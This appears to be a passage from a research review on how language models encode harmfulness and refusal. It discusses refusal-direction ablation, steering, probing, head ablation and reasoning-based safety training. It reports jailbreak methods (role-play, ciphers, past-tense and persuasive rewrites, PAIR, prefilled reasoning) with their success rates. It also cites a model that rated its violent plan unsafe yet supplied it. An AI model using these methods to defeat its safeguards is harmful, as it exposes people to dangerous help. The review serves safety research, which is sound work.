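To separate the sensor from the bell, researchers have looked for directions in the space of hidden states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. The usual way to compute it is to subtract the average hidden state for harmless requests, $B$, from the average for harmful ones, $A$:

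$$r=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Adding $r$ to the hidden states makes a model refuse harmless requests. Replacing each hidden state $h$ with $h-\hat{r}(\hat{r}\cdot h)$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, removes the direction, and the model then largely stops refusing. But aligned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two kinds of request cannot show whether $r$ represents harm or refusal.

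Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They took the hidden state for each request at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows the special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer was close to the harmful requests that it refused. By the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused, and the same request was now close to harmless requests that the model answered.

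This gave Zhao and colleagues a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, according to their slides. Adding either direction could make a model refuse, so they needed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different answers. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

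The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment, because a push towards refusal alone would not produce an affirmative answer. The unchanged "No" about the cake is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction probably just favours negative words, whatever the model's assessment. With a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", although a refusal signal presumably does not make a bomb seem harmless. A commenter on the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* similarly objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The team replied that the direction may be "more shallow" than a true refusal and may elicit refusal tokens directly.

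Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended the comparison to other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harm direction. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between them would misclassify about 0.6 percent of requests. The harm and refusal directions were again nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.16.

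The steering results were less consistent. Adding the harm direction flipped 33 percent of the harm judgements of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23 percent of those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a network, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with pushes of equal size along the harm direction and random control directions. In that test, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's answers and moved them slightly towards "safe", so only the Qwen result supports the causal claim. Zhao and colleagues had steered different models (Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3), so the Llama 3.1 failure does not refute their result, but it shows how much such results depend on the size of the push.

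The refusal signal is not specific to harm either. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer, such as one about a person who does not exist. Each of its 213 sets of four closely matched prompts contained a harmful request, an unanswerable question, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Features specific to safety or to missing knowledge appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

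That order fits poorly with Li and Kim's account, in which the reasoning direction is supposed to be based on safety. Their probing experiment measures a model's tendency to refuse, which seems to be largely the same whether the request is dangerous or the model doesn't know the answer. The safety grounds would have to come from a separate signal, such as the one Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction.

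### What pretraining supplies

If harm and refusal are separate signals, refusal training need not have created both. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it in the instruction-tuned version, which normally refused 98 percent of harmful requests. The tuned model refused 1 percent when they removed its own refusal direction, but still refused 95 percent when they instead removed the pretrained model's direction. Adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent.

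The same team tested whether training had rearranged the hidden states so much that no direction from the pretrained model would still work. They computed a truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones, in both models. The pretrained model's direction flipped the tuned model's true-or-false answers about as well as the tuned model's own direction did. So training preserved the representation of truth but gave the model a largely new refusal signal.

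The pretrained model's direction can still affect refusals after tuning. Adding it to a version of Llama 3.1 with only supervised fine-tuning made the model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, although removing it did not affect its responses to harmful ones. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a refusal direction from a tuned model worked in its pretrained counterpart. A pretrained model can evidently write refusals, since its training text must contain many, but harmful requests don't reliably trigger them.

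Reblitz-Richardson tracked both signals in OLMo-3-7B, using checkpoints released from throughout its training. The refusal directions before and after alignment had a cosine similarity of 0.155. Unrelated directions in that space would typically have a similarity of about 0.012, so the pretrained model had a weak precursor of the later signal. The similarity did not grow over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining. By contrast, a probe that separated morally loaded text from neutral text was already 100 percent accurate early in pretraining and remained so through alignment.

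Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm direction lies mostly outside the part of the space that represents moral content, so the early emergence of one does not show that the other emerges early too. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* gives more direct evidence. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining steered the tuned model as expected, but only modestly, and directions from any later stage steered it much more effectively. Pretraining therefore seems to give a model some ability to recognise harm. Later training may improve that ability or connect it more firmly to the model's behaviour, and steering alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

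### Readable information and used information

Much of this evidence shows that researchers can read harm from the hidden states, not that the model uses the same information to decide whether to refuse. Suppose that a toy model represents each request by two numbers. The first, $a$, is 1 if answering would help someone cause harm, and the second, $k$, is 1 if the request contains the word "kill". Otherwise each is 0. Let the model refuse according to this rule:

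$$P(\text{refuse})=\sigma(10k-5)$$

The model refuses the harmless question about killing a Linux process with a probability of about 0.993, and the harmful question about a neighbour's brakes with a probability of about 0.007. A probe that reads $a$ would still classify both requests correctly, and its perfect score would suggest that the model bases its refusals on harm. Changing $a$ inside the network would show that it doesn't, because the refusals would stay the same.

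High probe accuracy can also be misleading. A hidden state often contains about 4,000 numbers, so a linear probe can separate almost any few hundred training requests, however they are labeled. Researchers therefore score probes on new requests, but these often come from the same dataset and share its vocabulary. In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, the researchers suspected that this overlap had inflated their scores, so they had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. Without such a check, near-perfect accuracy may show only that the prompts are easy to tell apart. Hu and colleagues, for instance, still got nearly 100 percent accuracy after deactivating the attention heads most important for reasoning.

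A stronger test is to copy parts of a model's internal activity from one run into another. Reblitz-Richardson did this with pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly, and measured how much the copying changed the model's leaning towards refusal and its moral judgement of the request. Copying only the part of the activity that represents moral content showed how much the refusal and the judgement each depended on that content.

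In OLMo-3, this limited swap reproduced 66 percent of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but only 24 percent of its effect on refusal. The effect on refusal stopped rising once the swap included the three main moral directions, at about the level that the harm direction reached alone. OLMo-3's refusals seem to use a narrow signal of harm and little of the other moral content that the model represents and uses elsewhere. With only 42 pairs, however, the confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. Llama 3.1 showed no such gap, with 79 percent for judgement and 85 percent for refusal. Removing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1's moral judgements from 75 to about 60 percent but hardly changed OLMo-3's. Models therefore differ in how much of what they represent goes into their refusals, and a probe would not have revealed this difference.

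### The task that refusal training teaches

Refusal training appears mainly to teach a model when to refuse, by connecting information about the request to a general refusal signal. It probably does not teach the model to recognize harm from scratch, because pretrained models already represent some of the relevant information, and because training changes the refusal signal much more than the truthfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely altered its representation of harmfulness. If training on responses can remove refusals this way, it can plausibly also add them without teaching the model much more about recognizing harm.

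Li and Kim are therefore right that aligned models make something like a binary choice, but their experiments do not show that harm determines it. The mistaken refusals that Zhao and colleagues studied suggest that sometimes it does not. At the end of the instruction, the harmless requests that a model refused looked much like those it answered, so something other than the harm signal must have led to the refusal. Alarming words are an obvious candidate. If they are the cause, refusal depends partly on cues, as the underspecification argument would predict.

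This makes the problem narrower than Li and Kim describe. On their account, the model must learn a safety-related reasoning task from refusals, so developers would have to supply the missing judgement. But if the model already recognises much of the harm, developers might only need to make that recognition control its refusals. *HARC* (2026) takes this second approach, with a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

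Refusal training may mainly teach a model to refuse requests it could already recognize as harmful. The evidence for this narrower account is still indirect, because most of it compares models whose training differed in many ways besides refusals. Li and Kim's paired models would allow a cleaner test, since each aligned model differs from its unaligned partner only in the safety training. Researchers could measure how well each model separates harmful from harmless requests when the wording gives no clue. The two should do about equally well if the narrower account is right, whereas the aligned model should do clearly better if refusal training teaches the classification itself.

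## Whether refusals depend on reasoning

If refusal training mainly connects an existing signal of harm to a refusal, a model could refuse a request without reasoning about why it is harmful. Hu and colleagues tested this. They suspected that refusals rest on shallow heuristics, in which case damaging a model's ability to reason should leave its refusals intact.

### Disabling the heads that reasoning uses

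Hu and colleagues first identified the attention heads that matter for reasoning, then switched them off. To find these heads, they trained a separate probe on the output of every head at the last token of the input. For the safety task, the probes classified inputs as harmful requests, some of them from AdvBench, or harmless questions that people had typed into a search engine. For the reasoning task, each input was a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed by an answer that the probes classified as right or wrong. Each task had 500 examples of each kind, with 70 percent used for training the probes and 30 percent for testing.

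The safety probes were nearly 100 percent accurate in every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The reasoning probes stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance, through the first 11 layers and rose to just over 60 percent later. Hu and colleagues think the model analyses the question in the first 11 layers so that later layers can judge the answer. They picked the 10 percent of heads in the first 11 layers with the most accurate reasoning probes and set their weights to zero. In Llama-2-7B, this removes about 35 of the model's 1,024 heads.

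In the damaged models, the reasoning probes fell to about 50 percent in the later layers too, while the safety probes stayed close to 100 percent. Hu and colleagues also had the models answer the same prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the responses were safe. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy before | Reasoning accuracy after | Safe responses before | Safe responses after |
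|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4 | 23.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7 | 33.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 32.8 | 97.0 | 98.2 |

Each CommonsenseQA question has five answer choices, so guessing would score 20 percent, and Llama-2-7B had little of its ability left. Hu and colleagues conclude that current safety alignment "does not depend on deep reasoning".

### Objections to the experiment

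The choice of heads is doubtful, because almost all the reasoning probes in the first 11 layers were near chance. With 300 test examples, a probe that has learned nothing will typically score within about 3 points of 50 percent. If several hundred such probes make independent errors, the best tenth will average about 55 percent by luck. The selected heads may therefore have no special role in reasoning.

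Hu and colleagues do not report a control in which they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. If switching off random heads did as much damage, the heads they selected would not be "reasoning-critical", as they call them. Even then, the models would have lost much of their accuracy on CommonsenseQA while their responses stayed safe, so the main result does not depend entirely on the control.

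Other work shows that the choice of heads can matter a great deal. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), removing a single head from Llama-2-7B-Chat, chosen for its effect on safety, raised average attack success from 4 to 64 percent. Because losing one head can weaken this model's refusals so much, their survival after the loss of some 35 other heads is more informative. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did include random heads as a control, and found that removing heads linked to refusal from Qwen3-4B weakened refusal more than removing random ones.

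A larger problem is that the two tasks differ in difficulty. Damage to a network can ruin performance on a hard task but not on an easy one, even if both use the same parts. The harmful requests were direct, and aligned models almost always refuse those. Hu and colleagues did not try jailbreaks on the damaged models. A response can also be safe without being a refusal. Llama Guard would presumably rate harmless nonsense as safe, and a model that can no longer answer commonsense questions may also be worse at writing a usable guide to burglary.

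The probing results are even weaker evidence. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on similar datasets and got accuracies above 98 percent. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95 percent on the same data, and probes on the first layer scored 94 to 98 percent. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the phrasing, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about bread, the probes classified most of the new requests as malicious. Rewording these harmless requests restored most of the accuracy. The probes also failed on unfamiliar datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5 to 41.7 percent on AdvBench when its harmful training examples came from outside AdvBench.

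These probes were underspecified in the same way as the keyword rule, because phrasing and harm were correlated in their training data. Hu and colleagues compared AdvBench's commands with search queries, so their safety probes could also have relied on phrasing. If they did, the near-perfect scores after the damage show only that the models still represented how a request was worded. The models themselves may identify harmful requests more accurately than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5 percent correctly in each dataset.

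CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, not reasoning in the sense of the internal classification that Li and Kim describe or the written deliberation that OpenAI describes. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a model can refuse plainly harmful requests after losing much of its commonsense ability, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model needs reasoning to recognize disguised ones.

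### Adding reasons to the training examples

Hu and colleagues then tested the effect of adding reasoning to the training data. They fine-tuned pretrained models on four versions of a 20,000-example dataset. The ordinary version contained only general instructions and answers. The safety version replaced 4,000 of these with harmful requests and refusals. The other two versions were the same datasets with written reasoning added. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning from each request and its existing answer. The reasoning explained either what was harmful about the request and why to refuse it, or why the request was safe and how to answer it.

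The test used SorryBench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories. The requests appear in plain form and in 20 altered forms, such as slang, persuasive appeals, ciphers and other languages. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With safety examples | With reasoning alone | With safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39.7 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 7.6 |
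| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0 | 11.3 | 24.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0 | 30.2 | 25.2 | 6.6 |

Safety reasoning gave the lowest rate in every model, but its advantage over bare refusals varied widely. If safety examples and reasoning each cut the rate by the same proportion when combined as when used separately, Llama-2 and Mistral would both end up at about 18.6 percent. Their actual rates were far lower. The same calculation gives 8.5 percent for Llama-3.2 and 4.5 percent for Llama-3.1, close to their actual rates. So reasoning and refusals reinforced each other only in the two models where bare refusals had worked badly.

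Even when the requests were not disguised, Llama-2 trained on bare refusals gave harmful answers to 43.9 percent of them, compared with 6.4 percent for Meta's own chat version. Across all forms of the requests, Meta's version gave harmful answers an average of 5.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the model trained on safety reasoning. Training on written reasons therefore seems to make efficient use of 4,000 examples, but a developer with more data and other methods can match the result without them.

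Adding reasoning to the safety examples also helped little against persuasive appeals, where the reasoning hypothesis would lead us to expect a gain because these appeals supply bad reasons that a model could learn to reject. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to them fell only from 9.7 to 7.6 percent, and the rates of the two newer Llama models rose by about one point each. Llama-2's large gain was on requests in other languages, where its rate fell from 50.3 to 7.8 percent. Even the pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of encoded requests, presumably because it could not read them, so we can learn little from the cipher results.

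The cause of the gains is hard to identify for two reasons. First, the reasoning includes a safety label as well as the grounds for it, and Hu and colleagues did not train a model on labels alone. Second, they did not measure over-refusal. They tested usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, on which all four versions of Llama-2 scored about 44 or 45 percent. A model that had learned to refuse anything alarming could do equally well on it.

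However, general reasoning skill is not enough to make a model resist attacks. In the same test, attacks on Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained for tasks such as mathematics, succeeded an average of 47.2 percent of the time.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Training on safety reasoning still left some failures, and in about 15 percent of them the reasoning and the answer did not match. The model either reasoned correctly that a request was harmful but gave a harmful answer, or reasoned badly but gave a safe one. Hu and colleagues counted a safe answer as a failure if the reasoning contained harmful content.

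Ordinary DPO compares whole responses, but Hu and colleagues' variant, alignment-weighted DPO, treats the reasoning and the answer separately. The model writes five responses to each jailbreak prompt, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole from 0 to 1. Two responses form a pair if their overall scores differ by more than 0.5. Let $d_r$ be the difference between their reasoning scores and $d_a$ the difference between their answer scores. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the loss is:

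$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}^{r}_{\text{DPO}}+\frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}^{a}_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{r}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss on the reasoning tokens, and $\mathcal{L}^{a}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss on the answer tokens. Suppose two responses to the burglary request both reason that it is harmful, but one refuses and the other supplies a guide. Their reasoning scores 0.1 and 0.2, and their answers score 0 and 0.9. The difference is 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.9 for the answers, so nine tenths of the weight goes to the answer, which contains the mistake.

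The method brought average attack success down to 3.4 percent for Llama-2 and below 1 percent for the other three models. Most of that improvement probably comes from preference training in general, since standard DPO on the same data reached 1.8 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.8 percent for the weighted version. About four fifths of this gap came from encoded requests, on which standard DPO's results varied greatly between ciphers. The scores used to set the weights are also noisy. When Hu and colleagues reworded the instructions to GPT-4o, the old and new scores correlated at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning.

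Hu and colleagues added a marker to the end of each prompt to make the trained Llama-3.2-3B skip its reasoning, and attack success rose only from 0.58 to 0.76 percent. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also suggests that the model no longer needs to write out its reasons in order to refuse. Training on reasons may improve the model's immediate reaction to a request, much as practice does for a person, without making each refusal depend on deliberation.

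### How much safety the last layer can supply

A different experiment asks how much processing alignment has to add to a pretrained model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* freezes all the layers of the pretrained model except the last step, a matrix $W$ that turns the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. If $f(x)$ is that hidden state for the text $x$, the modified model computes the scores as:

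$$\hat{l}=(W+\Delta W)\,f(x)$$

The researchers train only $\Delta W$, by minimising the KL divergence between the modified model's next-token predictions and the aligned model's. They call whatever $\Delta W$ can learn "superficial knowledge", because it changes the model's choice of words but not how the model processes the text.

The modification recovered nearly all of the safety gain from alignment on direct requests. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave answers at the highest level of harmfulness to 66 of 100 AdvBench requests, while the aligned and modified versions gave none. In Mistral, the modification reduced the rate from 92 to 12 percent, compared with 6 percent for the aligned model. The same method recovered on average only 58 percent of Llama-2's gain in mathematics and 78 percent of its gain in truthfulness. On one problem about pastry prices, the modified model copied the aligned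 model's orderly layout but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

In a second version of the method, the add-on receives only the pretrained model's scores for the most likely next tokens, not the hidden state. It still eliminated the most harmful answers in Llama-2-7B, and the same add-on did so in the 13-billion-parameter model too. After fine-tuning had raised the chat model's rate of such answers to 96 percent, reattaching the add-on cut it to 8 percent.

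These results fit the view that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to recognise an openly harmful request. They show that alignment need not add much processing. Refusing such a request may still involve reasoning, because the frozen layers process the whole request before $\Delta W$ acts on the result. "Superficial" is a little misleading here, since a rule that turns a sign of harm into a refusal decides what the model does as well as how it words its answer.

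The test requests were direct, and the add-on had trained on other requests from the same dataset, AdvBench, so it could have learned that dataset's typical phrasing. The researchers tested neither jailbreaks nor harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the results don't show whether a change to the last layer could handle either. The change also doesn't account for all of alignment. The modified model matched the aligned one closely over roughly the first ten tokens of a response but less well after that. The researchers attribute the later difference to reasoning and the use of context.

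### Whether a refusal without reasoning is a bad one

A model can be right to refuse a harmful request immediately, just as a person asked to help poison a neighbour does not need to think it over. Immediate refusals are faulty when something other than harm triggers them, and the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately suggests that this sometimes happens.

Reasoning can also make models less safe. Yan and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and all four gave harmful responses more often with it on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 23.1 percent with thinking and 7.6 percent without. The models' reasoning tended to focus on how to carry out the request. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found a smaller effect in training. Removing the reasoning from refusal examples lowered the harmfulness score of the smallest Qwen3 model from 29.6 to 27.0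 percent, but also somewhat weakened its general reasoning. Harmfulness did not fall in every model tested.

Even when a refusal depends on written reasoning, it can depend largely on how that reasoning begins. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several chains of thought for each prompt from four reasoning models, then several answers for each chain. Answers varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the reasoning did influence whether the models refused. But in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output), the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused. The model nearly always complied when the chain began with it "trying to figure out" how someone might commit identity theft, and always refused when the chain began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do so. It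 seems to have been responding to a new kind of cue more than deliberating.

GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, reached its decision more gradually. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied with 6 of 10 requests that it had previously refused. The opposite argument made it refuse all 7 of the harmless requests tested. These samples are small, but they show the risk in making refusals depend on reasoning, since an attacker who can write part of the reasoning can supply an argument for complying.

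Refusals that are tied to a model's general abilities also have an advantage, because they seem to be harder to remove without damaging those abilities. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the four reasoning models, harmful compliance rose less reliably than it does in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5 to 30 percent.

The case for reasoning is strongest when the wording of a request is a poor guide to its harm. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) argues that a model may need no specific reasoning to refuse every harmful or ambiguous prompt, and that training on these blanket refusals could even weaken its reasoning. Answering in a way that suits the context requires more reasoning. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this by comparing safety examples that contained a refusal statement, a rationale,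 or both. Models given only the rationale wrongly refused fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and they did best when the rationale addressed the particular request.

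## Whether models have safety knowledge that they fail to use

A model that complies with a disguised request may lack the knowledge that the request is harmful, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that models have most of this knowledge but that refusal training fails to make them use it.

### Drawing many responses to one attack

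Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests paired with direct refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They used two training sets, one with 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and the other with 5,000 and 30,000. They tested the model on plainly worded illegal instructions, which resembled the training examples, and on four out-of-distribution attacks. Jailbreak Chat attacks wrap a request in role-play prompts popular online. Self Cipher attacks combine a claim that the conversation is in cipher with examples of harmful questions and answers. Past Tense attacks rephrase a request as a question about how people used to do something, and persuasive attacks add a fictional or professional pretext.

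Most tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one response per prompt. Wang and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling, drawing N responses at random from the model's probabilities. They counted an attack as a failure if the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged at least one of the N responses safe. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the model trained on the larger set.

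| Attack | Greedy | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal instructions | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| Self Cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Past Tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Persuasive | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |

With 128 responses, attack success was on average 60 percent lower than with greedy decoding. This must be a relative reduction, because the model trained on the smaller set had an average rate of only about 58 percent on the four unfamiliar attacks to begin with. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough "latent" safety knowledge to handle these attacks.

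### Chance and the outside judge

Best-of-N sampling is a very lenient test. If each response independently has a probability $p$ of counting as safe, the attack succeeds only when all $N$ responses are unsafe, with probability $(1-p)^N$. With $p=0.02$, a model would help attackers 98 percent of the time when sampled once, yet look robust under best-of-128 sampling, where the attack success rate is only about 7.5 percent.

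The 2 percent could also come from errors by the judge. If Llama Guard wrongly labeled 2 percent of harmful responses as safe, and its errors were independent, the rate would fall just as far for a model that never gave a safe response. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that safety classifiers can take refusal-like phrases as a sign that a harmful response is safe, which could cause such errors.

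Repeated sampling also uncovers rare harmful responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 50 harmful goals without an attack prompt. By an informal count, about 42 percent of the goals received at least one harmful response. If one safe response in 128 showed that a model had safety knowledge, then by the same reasoning one harmful response in 100 would show that it lacked it. The paper treats its result as evidence about behaviour, not about what knowledge the parameters contain.

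Wang and colleagues also raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0 for greedy decoding to 1 for best-of-N. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Some safe responses may therefore depend on a lucky first word, which would fit the view that alignment mainly affects the opening tokens.

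However, chance that affects all prompts equally cannot explain the results. If every persuasive prompt had the same $p$, the 64 percent success rate at 8 responses would imply a rate of $0.64^8$, or about 3 percent, at 64 responses, but the actual rate was 32 percent. Safe responses were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, so the model was sensitive to some difference between them, possibly how visible the harm was. But 16 of the 50 persuasive prompts drew no safe response in 64 attempts, and the test provides no evidence of safety knowledge for those.

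A better test would have the model assess safety itself, without an outside judge. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) comes close by asking models to check the safety of the content before doing the task. The rate of harmful responses then dropped below 5 percent in several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Every model's decision to refuse or proceed matched its own judgement more than 93.5 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge, because the judgement was the model's own. Still, asking for a safety check gives the model a hint that something may be wrong, which an attacker will not supply.

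### An error bound from domain adaptation

To explain why refusal training leaves the knowledge unused, Wang and colleagues borrow a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then face another. In its informal version, the result is:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}(M_\theta)\le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(M_\theta)+d_{M_\theta}(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

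Here $M_\theta$ is the model and $\epsilon$ is its error, which they take to be the attack success rate. The first term on the right is the error on familiar prompts. The second is the distance between familiar and unfamiliar prompts in the model's hidden states. The last, $\lambda$, is the error that would remain however well the training went, because the model's capacity is limited.

In the table, greedy decoding gave an error of 3.5 percent on plain instructions and 92 percent on persuasive attacks. If the bound holds for these figures, its last two terms, the distance and $\lambda$, must add up to at least 88.5 percentage points. A model without the necessary knowledge would presumably have a large $\lambda$. If the best-of-N results show that the model has the knowledge, the distance must account for most of the increase in error.

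More data reduced the first term but did not reliably help with unfamiliar attacks. The larger training set cut greedy attack success from 7.5 to 3.5 percent on plain instructions and from 66 to 50 percent on Past Tense. Attack success rose on the other three attacks, for example from 84 to 92 percent on persuasive ones. This fits the underspecification argument, and Wang and colleagues call refusal supervision "under-specified".

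Wang and colleagues plotted hidden states from the 22nd layer instead of calculating the distance. They used principal component analysis, which reduces many dimensions to the few along which the data vary most. Plain illegal instructions formed a group well apart from helpful requests. The unfamiliar attacks lay apart from the illegal instructions and overlapped with the helpful requests. For comparison, they plotted two models trained with methods that act directly on hidden states, latent adversarial training (LAT) and representation rerouting (RR). In both, all the attacks were separate from the helpful requests. But those models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, so the training method was not the only difference.

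The plot seems to conflict with the idea of unused knowledge, because if an attack looks like a helpful request inside the network, the model may not have recognised the harm at all. But the plot shows only two dimensions, and another dimension could separate the attacks from helpful requests. The overlap could also reflect the model's decision to comply, as in the end-of-prompt hidden states that Zhao and colleagues studied. The bound cannot settle the cause either, since a large distance allows a high error but does not guarantee one.

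### Training with guidelines

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the model on written reasoning. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines to break the problem into steps, explore several approaches, reflect on its progress, score its safety from 0 to 1, and review those scores before answering. They kept only the responses whose reasoning followed the guidelines and whose answer was a refusal. They then used context distillation, training the smaller model to produce both the reasoning and the answer from the request alone, without the guidelines.

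They repeated the process with two other teacher models in place of GPT-4o. The table gives attack success rates in percent with greedy decoding.

| Training | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher | Past Tense | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 45.5 | 58.0 | 50.0 | 92.0 |
| Reasoning from GPT-4o | 4.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 44.0 |
| Reasoning from Qwen2.5-72B | 17.5 | 2.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning from a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37.0 | 26.5 | 64.0 | 80.0 |

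Training on reasoning written by GPT-4o lowered attack success by an average of about 45 percentage points. However, the results depended heavily on which teacher model wrote the reasoning. With the weakest teacher, the student did worse on the Past Tense attack than after training on refusals alone. The choice of teacher should matter less if training only brought out what the student already knew, so some of the gain probably came from knowledge that was new to the student.

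Adding guidelines about the user's intent, historical context and other considerations helped with all three teachers. With the weakest teacher, the added guidelines cut the success rate of persuasive attacks from 80 to 42 percent. This supports the underspecification argument, since the guidelines specify more of what a model should consider.

Wang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller training set. On Jailbreak Chat, the attack success rate was 31.5 percent with bare refusals and 30 percent with step-by-step reasoning alone. It fell to 11 percent when they added reflection and safety scores, and to 4.5 percent when they added the final review. On Self Cipher, reasoning alone cut the rate from 50 to 2.5 percent. Without the final review, a model could ignore its own safety score. In one example, it gave its draft plan for a violent protest a score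 of 0.0, then gave the user a plan anyway. This is the paper's clearest case of a model failing to use safety knowledge it has, although training had taught the model to write such scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the model trained on bare refusals and the one trained with guidelines against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against the refusal-trained model and 68 percent against the other. When they added a sentence to the prompt asking for attention to safety "even in virtual situation", the first rate stayed at 96 percent and the second fell to 14 percent. If the refusal-trained model had the relevant knowledge, this hint was not enough to bring it out.

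Methods that don't rely on written reasoning can also improve on refusal training. With Wang and colleagues' guideline method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, persuasive attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for RR and 2 percent for LAT, neither of which relies on written reasoning. LAT was worse at avoiding over-refusal, though, scoring 80 percent on *XSTest* compared with 92 percent for the guideline method.

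### A safety signal within harmful responses

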